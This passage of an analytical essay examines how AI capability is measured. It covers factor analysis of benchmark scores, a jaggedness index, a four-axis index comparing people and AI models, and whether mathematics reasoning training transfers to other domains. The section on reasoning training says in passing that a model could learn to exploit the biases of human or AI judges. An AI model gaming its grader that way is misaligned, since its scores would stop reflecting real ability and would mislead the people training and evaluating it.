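A more important part of the team's argument still holds. Factor analysis works only on differences between the test-takers in the sample. An ability that nearly all AI models of a generation have, or that they all lack, explains none of those differences, so the analysis won't find it. If every AI model in the example also scored 100% on a spelling test and 0% on a test of judging from a video whether a knot will hold, neither test would change the number of factors. A finding of one factor therefore means that the models in the sample differ mainly in one way, not that they have only one ability.

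This also means that the number of factors can change while the tests stay the same. If a developer trained the earlier AI model, which scored 73% on the exam, until it could read 80% of the clocks, its exam score would still imply a capability of 140, but its clock score would imply 169. It would beat the newer model on clocks and lose to it on the exam, so a single number could no longer rank the two models on both tests. Developers could always have trained clock-reading separately, but factor analysis would report a second factor only once the sample included enough models trained this way.

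According to the ADeLe Team, factor analysis works better for people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades making their tests diverse. AI models change every few months, and many studies of them rely on a narrow set of benchmarks. The team therefore defines 18 capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores. This avoids the blind spot, but people have to decide what the capabilities are.

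Forecasts based on a single factor are most reliable for new AI models that developers build in the same way as the old ones. They are little help in predicting what would happen if a developer trained a model on something nobody had trained a model on before.

### A number for jaggedness

If jaggedness is a difference from people, one can try to measure it. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which starts by expressing an AI model's result on each task in human terms:

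z = (AI model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the AI model is two standard deviations above the human average. To stop a few extreme results from dominating, the researchers cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these capped values across all the tasks:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z. A smooth AI model, with the same z on every task, has a J of 0. The highest possible J is the cap.

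The AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles illustrate the calculation. Human contestants average 6.24 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| AI model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
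| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues conclude that, in this simplified case, Gemini is becoming smoother. They present the numbers as an illustration and leave real measurements to future research.

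That caution is right, because two tasks provide very little evidence. The maximum AIME score of 15 gives a z of 2.50, while 100% on the puzzles gives a z of only 1.57. An AI model with perfect scores on both would have a J of about 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged, even though it had no weakness that either test could detect.

The J values also depend on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from contestants, who are far better at mathematics than most people. If the comparison were with the general public, both Gemini models would probably reach the cap of 3 on AIME, which would raise their J values to about 2.0 and 1.3. Adding a third task could raise or lower the index.

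AI models can be as jagged as the index J allows and still differ from one another along a single dimension, so even a good estimate of J would not show whether AI capability has one dimension. Suppose people in the exam-and-clock example average 20% on the exam and 90% on the clocks, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 points. Both AI models would then hit the upper cap on the exam and the lower cap on the clocks, giving each a J of 3, the highest possible value.

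### People and AI models on four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, encountered the problem from the example in real data. In March 2026 it added groups of people to the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, treating each group as another AI model. When it used all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above experts in their own field.

The lab's explanation is that average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, while skilled people had mostly taken difficult science tests. In the invented example, a person who took only the clock test would get a capability of 177, while an expert who took only the exam and scored 80% would get 144.

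Missing data caused some of this. When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high. In its main analysis, the lab instead dropped eight benchmarks that were easy for people and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. The human groups then fell into a sensible order, and the best AI models appeared to have passed experts in 2025. But this single scale worked for both people and AI only because the lab had removed the tests on which they differed most.

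In September 2026 the lab published a version that keeps those benchmarks but replaces the single capability with four. Each test-taker has a level on each of four axes, and each benchmark has four weights that determine how much each axis counts towards its score. The formula adds up the weighted levels, compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, and converts the result into a score with the usual S-shaped curve. For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score that guessing would earn. Because the formula adds the weighted levels, strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another.

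The fit includes nine human tiers, from the average human to committees of experts, with two tiers for high-school students. The lab named the axes after looking at which benchmarks depended most on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above the average human, around the skilled generalist, below experts | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
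| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching the skilled generalist | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and school science | Below people, but no leading model has taken the defining tests | None |

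Four axes predict scores much better than one. The lab estimated how well each version would predict a score it had not seen, and summed the log probabilities that the version gave to the true scores. The four-axis version did about 1,000 points better than the one-axis version, with a standard error of 33. The three-axis version was 191 points behind the four-axis version, so most of the improvement came from the first two extra axes.

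This comparison mixes people and AI models, so it does not cleanly test whether AI models alone vary along one dimension. But the table contains only 52 human scores, which would have to account for almost 20 points each to explain the whole gain. That seems unlikely, although the human scores may also have distorted the one-axis fit for AI models. Some of the gain probably comes from real differences between AI models, which would be evidence of unevenness between them.

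The positions on the axes are less certain than the improvement in prediction. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores to estimate four abilities from. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. One requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The other favors estimates in which each new AI model in a family is better than the one before. Both are reasonable, but the first means that the sensible order of the human tiers was assumed rather than discovered. Where data are scarce, the second builds in some of the progress that the forecasts then extend.

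Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, while fitting the scores equally well. In the six, the best AI models had probably passed the average human on fluid intelligence, but in the four they had not. The four runs also placed people much lower on the agentic axis, so that AI models would soon pass every tier. The lab's table has no human scores for the benchmarks that define this axis, so where people fall on it depends on a few results from other tests and on the assumptions.

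The crossing dates come from extending the trend of about the last 18 months in a straight line, and their 95% ranges span several years.

The science result also needs care, because the tests reward broad recall and no person remembers as many facts as a language model. Every AI model since 2023, including ones that nobody would have trusted to do research, scores above all the human tiers. On one set of chemistry questions, experts with PhDs in the field scored 43%, against 81% for the best AI model. The lab itself says that this axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

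### Do the same tests measure the same thing?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more basic objection to comparisons like these. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she points out that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam can help predict who will make a competent lawyer because people with the knowledge and reasoning it requires usually have other skills that lawyers need. An AI model might pass without those skills.

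In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that human tests exist to tell people apart or to judge whether someone is fit for a task, so their designers take for granted the basic features of intelligence that all people share. A bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether someone can count the mugs on a table. The ADeLe Team found the same limitation in factor analysis, but here the sample is people.

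Mitchell's own research shows how equal scores can come from different abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, describes a study using a simpler version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, each about one concept, such as horizontal and vertical. Her group asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve the puzzles and state the rule they had used. When they got a puzzle right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with only about 70% for the AI models.

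If a person and an AI model both scored 80%, the person would have solved about 72% of the puzzles with the intended rule and the AI model about 56%. Some of the AI models' rules relied on features people couldn't see. The models received the coloured grids as numbers, and Gemini once based its rule on the numerical properties of the colour codes.

A low score can also understate a model's reasoning. When the group gave the AI models pictures instead of numbers, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. These models are now old, and the percentages may be different for newer ones, but you still couldn't tell from a score alone which rule a model had used.

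Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in every group that takes it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't interpret an AI model's score on a human test as we would a person's unless we check this first. One way to check is to fit the test separately to people and to AI models and see whether the results differ by more than chance. The exam and clock test would fail, since the clocks are 36 points easier than the exam for people but 25 points harder for AI models.

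The four-axis index gives each benchmark the same difficulty and weights for people and AI models, so it assumes measurement invariance. The 52 human scores, spread over nine tiers, are too few to test that assumption properly. An AI model and a person at the same level of "fluid intelligence" have done about equally well on the same kind of puzzle, but they may have used different methods and may not do equally well on another kind.

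An AI model's score on one task can help predict its score on another, as long as the prediction is based on other AI models rather than on people. In the invented example, anyone who knows how other models performed and that a model scored 88% on the exam can predict that it will read 38% of the clocks. The fit by Ho and colleagues, which accounted for most of the variation on the benchmarks with the most scores, suggests that such predictions often work in practice. Mitchell's claim that, while one skill often predicts similar skills in people, "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI" is therefore too strong.

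Mitchell's objection is strongest when someone uses a human test to predict how an AI model will do in a human job, because a high score on a test such as a mathematics exam matters mainly for what it predicts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still thought in August 2026 that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. But her objection has little force when the result is valuable in itself, as a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be however the AI model found it.

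## How much of the difference between models does one factor explain?

An AI model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming too. To measure how strong this tendency is, researchers apply factor analysis and similar methods to the scores of many AI models. In most studies the largest factor accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the variation, but the percentage depends heavily on the method and on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

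### From correlations to factors

The raw material is a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. To calculate it, one first standardises each column into z values, as for the jaggedness index, but relative to the average AI model instead of the average person. The correlation is the average, over all models, of the product of their two standardised scores:

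r = average of (z₁ × z₂)

If models that are above average on one benchmark tend to be above average on the other, r is positive. Its highest value is 1, and it is around 0 when the scores are unrelated. A correlation matrix lists r for every pair of benchmarks. Here is one with invented numbers:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Debugging | Web design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
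| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debugging | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Web design | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, but they are higher within mathematics and within programming than between the two. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the study of such patterns to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained these correlations.

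Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between AI models, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. In the example, the first component gives every benchmark a weight of 0.5, so it is close to a plain average. It has a variance of 3. The four standardised benchmarks each have a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 3 of the total of 4, or 75%.

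The second component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it gives each of the two mathematics benchmarks a weight of +0.5 and each of the two programming benchmarks a weight of −0.5, so it measures whether a model is relatively better at mathematics or programming, regardless of how good it is overall. It accounts for 15% of the variance, and the remaining two components account for 5% each.

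Even with four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain at least 25% of the variance, and usually more by chance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that explain more variance than the random ones.

Factor analysis has a similar purpose but treats each score as a shared part plus a part peculiar to the benchmark:

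z = λg + e

Here g is the AI model's level on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and e is everything else, including noise. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor explains. If there were only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks would be the product of their loadings, so two loadings of 0.9 would give a correlation of 0.81.

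In the example, algebra and debugging have only the general factor in common, so their correlation of 0.6 means that this factor explains 60% of the variation in each. Algebra and geometry share another 20%, and the last 20% is specific to each benchmark. The first principal component accounted for 75% because it included some of those other parts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis in effect assumes there is no measurement error. Its percentages therefore tend to be higher than those from factor analysis.

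### Three factors or one?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The models included GPT-3 and its contemporaries, some of which had not been trained to follow instructions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next word of ordinary text.

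Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which had no such training, scored highest on language modelling and had mediocre scores on the other two factors. Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability can impair another.

Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for a factor analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored more than three standard deviations above the average on it, while the next best model scored about one above. By my calculation from the published factor scores, these two account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so a different sample of models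 could easily have produced a different factor.

A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found one dominant factor. It began with 3,862 openly available models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. This general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

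Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, based on a theory of human intelligence. Neither that structure nor a single factor fit the data, so they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, so some of the agreement between tests is agreement between parts of the same exam. None of the tests measured spatial ability.

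The result is similar for more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper presents this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

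### General capability and "Claudiness"

The most informative second dimension comes from the data behind the ECI. For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, the analyst used benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. The first component held about half the variance and had only positive weights. The second was much smaller. These are the seven largest weights in each:

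| First component | Weight | Second component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.30 | The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 |
| Aider polyglot (editing code) | 0.29 | OSUniverse (desktop tasks) | 0.37 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.28 | VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 0.27 | OSWorld (operating a computer) | 0.35 |
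| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 0.27 | Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| Balrog (games) | 0.27 | VPCT (predicting where a ball will fall) | −0.28 |
| WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) | 0.26 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | −0.26 |

A model scores high on the second component if it is good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than its general level would suggest. When the analyst showed this pattern to a colleague, the colleague answered, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the component could equally have been named after OpenAI.

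"Weaker on vision" may be too broad a description of Claude models. They did well on benchmarks for operating a desktop, which usually involves reading screenshots, so their weakness may have been in following motion or judging physical situations rather than in seeing in general.

In the parallel analysis, the first component was far larger than anything in random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The evidence for the second component is better than its size suggests, because it put five models from one company at one end and five from another company at the other. Random data would be unlikely to produce that split, since the analysis used no information about who made the models. The split also matched Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

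Weaker factors are hard to detect in a small table of scores. Kearns had 4,395 openly available models with complete results on 19 sets of reasoning questions, and parallel analysis supported five factors. Near-copies among these models share quirks and probably account for part of this result, since Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove them. Even so, finding only one factor among a few dozen models doesn't show that there is only one.

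### Claude's profile in points

Later results let us check whether Claude's profile lasted. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI, then finds the capability score that best fits an AI model's results in that domain alone. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model can be scored on as few as two benchmarks in a domain, so individual scores can be noisy. The method also scales each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can be used to compare models but not the long-term progress of two domains.

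*Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in May that Claude models scored above their general ECI in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. They scored below it in mathematics, but the gap had narrowed, with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within one point of their general score. The newer models provide independent confirmation, at least for software, but the older ones don't because they also appear in the component analysis.

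A small gap on the ECI can make a large difference on particular tasks. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point is less than a month of progress, and the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering is about five months. Six points would raise a score from 50% to 78% on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, but only to 62% on a shallow one like WeirdML.

The weakness in mathematics didn't last. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the same tier in early 2026. FrontierMath was one of the benchmarks that had defined the "Claudiness" component, so a company's profile can be real and recur over several models but still disappear within a year.

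### What makes the general factor look larger

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the AI models, not the gaps between their scores. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' ranking on a coding test therefore predicts their ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding test.

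Some of these correlations are based on very few models, because Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Taking the median over many pairs removes much of that noise, but not errors that push most correlations in the same direction.

Release dates are the most obvious source of such errors. Epoch AI's data on time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Any sensible benchmark would rank those two in the same order. That agreement raises the correlations, but it is not evidence about whether two models released this month will rank the same way in law and in programming.

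Krakauer tried to remove this effect, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and analysed only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others too. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the general factor is more than a difference between old and new models.

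Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over roughly the next six months, and 64% after that. But the three periods cover eight, seven and four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance by chance, so the 64% figure provides almost no evidence about reasoning models.

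After Krakauer removed the first component from the scores, most of the benchmarks became negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but removing the component is enough to explain the average. When the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a gain on one benchmark has to come with losses on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more interesting: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school word problems with short programming tasks.

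Model size has a similar effect to release date. A model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tends to do better at everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share fell from about 62% to 49%.

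Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion, a stand-in for model size, is stronger than the data support. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and after he accounted for size, half the variance still lay along one component. The dominant factor did split into two large ones when he included size in the analysis and allowed for an S-shaped relation between capability and scores. But nearly the same split appeared when he allowed for the S-shape but left size out, and both new factors rose with size.

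I would also treat size differently from release date. The single-factor model doesn't specify why one AI model is more capable than another. If larger models are better at everything, that is the pattern the formula predicts, so adjusting for size removes some of the evidence for it. The adjustment is useful for testing whether models of the same size still differ mainly along one dimension. Kearns's results suggest that they do, though less strongly.

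Missing scores can also distort the results. An AI model could be included in Epoch AI's component analysis with only eight real scores. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar results. This tends to make the data more regular than real scores would, which favours a strong first component. It may also have strengthened the second component, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. Filling gaps in one Claude model's scores with results from the others would make them look more alike than they are.

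The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. In the invented matrix, replacing the two programming benchmarks with two more mathematics ones would raise all the correlations to 0.8 and the first component's share of the variance from 75% to 85%, without any change in the AI models. Real collections are similarly lopsided. Most of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch AI's first component test mathematics, code or reasoning. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to calculate a separate cybersecurity score.

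The choice of AI models also makes a general factor more likely to appear. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Most such systems are not in the data. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go, but it could not have answered any questions on most of these benchmarks. The general factor therefore describes differences among general-purpose models.

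### Chinese benchmarks with a weaker common factor

In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on a broader set of tasks, written in Chinese and covering fields such as medicine, law, finance and mathematics. They report a very different number, an "anisotropy" of 0.74, and conclude that modern models are highly specialised rather than generally superior.

Anisotropy here is 1 minus the average correlation between 22 dimensions of capability. A value of 0.74 therefore means that the average correlation is 0.26, not that specialisation explains 74% of the differences between models. With that average correlation, the first component must explain at least 29% of the variance. If the dimensions were unrelated, an average component would explain less than 5%. There is still a common factor, though it is much weaker than in the other studies.

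The same study's results for broader domains suggest that the average correlation may be higher than 0.26. For commercial models, the standard deviations of the seven domain scores range from 8 to 11 points. If the average correlation between domains were only 0.26, strengths and weaknesses would mostly cancel out, and the models' overall averages would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The actual figure is 7.6, which implies an average correlation of around 0.6. Combining several narrow dimensions into one domain raises correlations, so both figures can be correct. But 0.26 is clearly a poor estimate of the correlation between models' scores in domains such as medicine and law.

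Fang and colleagues also ranked the models under three sets of weights, one favouring language, one professional knowledge, and one reasoning and mathematics. On average, a model's highest and lowest positions were 11.4 places apart, compared with about five on older Chinese benchmarks. When the team gave 50 of the models the full set of questions instead of a sample, the shift was still 10.8 places, so sampling error can't explain it. However, 11 places is less than 4% of a ranking of 304 models. The shift matters mainly near the top, where Gemini 3 Pro went from first to twelfth.

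Some of the specialisation is also rather shallow. Models built for agentic work scored 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the specialised models having practised the exact tool-calling format that the test required. The difference is lasting and would matter to anyone using that format, but it may be weak evidence of which model would be better at planning the same work in another format.

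### How much is structure and how much is noise?

We can roughly estimate how much the general factor explains from Epoch AI's two rank correlations, using the same reasoning as for the invented matrix. Benchmarks from different categories have a median correlation of 0.68, so the general factor accounts for about 68% of the variation in a typical benchmark. Benchmarks from the same category have a median correlation of 0.79, so the domain accounts for about another 11%. The remaining 21% is specific to the individual benchmark.

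Only some of that last part is noise. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, luck gives a score a standard deviation of at most five points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they did on average in Ilić and Gignac's sample, luck explains about 6% of the variance. The other 15% would come from lasting differences, such as a narrow skill, familiarity with the format or training on similar questions.

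| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| General factor | 68% |
| Domain | 11% |
| Single benchmark, lasting | 15% |
| Luck | 6% |

These shares are approximate because they combine medians from one set of AI models with a standard deviation from another, and release dates probably inflate the first row. On small benchmarks, luck would account for more of the difference, and the other shares would shrink. Even so, most of what the general factor leaves unexplained seems to be systematic rather than random, and only part of that systematic variation follows recognisable domains such as mathematics or coding. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index is consistent with this. It predicted unseen scores better than a single axis did, although its data included people as well as AI models.

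The general factor explains less of the difference between models when their general capabilities are closer together. If general capability varies half as much as in the full sample, the variance due to the general factor falls to a quarter, from 68 to 17, while the other 32 stays the same. The general factor then explains only about 35% of the differences. This may be one reason why correlations were lower in ReLE, where scores varied much less from model to model than in Ilić and Gignac's sample. A single factor can therefore explain most of the differences among AI models since 2023 and still be a poor guide to choosing between today's best two or three.

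## Does training models to reason improve anything beyond mathematics and code?

AI models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too, but scores alone are not enough to tell why. Greg Burnham's "Claudiness" post for Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of the abilities at once.

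AI training has sometimes produced narrow skills and sometimes broad ones. AlphaGo's skill at Go was no use for anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham treats Claude's early weakness in mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had focused on coding.

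Suppose a company releases a model that scores ten points higher than its predecessor in both mathematics and law. Better mathematical reasoning may have helped with law, or the company may have bought training data from lawyers. The scores would look the same either way. Telling these explanations apart requires training a model on mathematics alone and then testing it on law. A gain in law would be transfer, or improvement in an untrained domain caused by training in another.

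### How reasoning training works

Most experiments on transfer use reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers after long written reasoning. Developers have relied on it since the first reasoning models of 2024, when the ECI began to rise faster.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe a typical version. The model gets a question with a known answer and makes eight attempts at it, each consisting of some reasoning and an answer. A program gives every attempt a reward, r, that depends on the answer and not on the reasoning. It then compares each attempt with the group:

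advantage = r − average r of the group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the correct attempts more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely. Reasoning that tends to come before correct answers therefore becomes more common, even though nobody shows the model how to reason. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

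Training models to reason requires grading a very large number of answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, with 512 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which comes to 1.6 million graded answers. This was a small academic experiment, but it still required more grading than people could have done.

Mathematics suits this method because a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the correct one. *BV-Blend* (2026) adds that such checks require few resources and avoid human or AI judges, whose biases a model could learn to exploit. For code, a program can run the model's solution against a set of tests. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check, plus trained grader models for answers with many possible wordings.

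There is no such check for whether an email is tactful. Developers instead train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as rewards, which are only as reliable as its predictions. The cheapest and most reliable training therefore covers only part of what people want from AI, and how much the rest improves depends on how well the gains from that training transfer.

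### Mathematics training, tested elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues published the newest controlled test in October 2026. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The problems came from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model in nearly the same way. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after reasoning training on mathematics in these three runs.

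| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
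| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Gains in programming, science, healthcare and planning track gains in mathematics. They are largest in the run where mathematics improved most, and near zero or negative for Gemma, which barely improved in mathematics. We would expect this pattern if these tasks share an ability, although there were only three runs.

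Cheng and colleagues emphasise how differently the two models responded. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. But Gemma barely improved at mathematics, so its poor results elsewhere are weak evidence against transfer. Its 2.2-point drop on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, could easily be due to chance.

The last four rows follow no such pattern. The Qwen model's scores for following instructions and spotting fabrications rose in one study and fell in the other, even though the training was almost the same. This casts doubt on the claim by Huan and colleagues that mathematics training improves performance even on tasks that require little reasoning.

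Some of the largest gains may have little to do with ability. Before reasoning training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other. Both studies tested the same model, so the difference must come from how the researchers posed or graded the questions. The model has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so it may have failed to give its answers in the expected form. Training could fix that without making it any better at planning.

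This matters for the number that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer, the transferability index. They divide each gain by the score before training, average these relative gains over a group of benchmarks, and compare the group with mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

The model's index score was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks requiring little reasoning. But the index divides each gain by the starting score, which gives great weight to benchmarks that started low. The rise on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%, while the other three benchmarks in its group gained between 7% and 37%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15 for other reasoning tasks. Without CoQA, which started at 10%, the index for tasks requiring little reasoning falls to about 5. The raw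 scores still show clear transfer to science and programming, but it is much smaller than the index suggests.

### Learning from rewards or from examples

Huan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The fine-tuned model scored 52.0% on AIME 2024, almost as high as the 55.7% from reasoning training. But its scores on other benchmarks often fell, including from 29.7% to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval.

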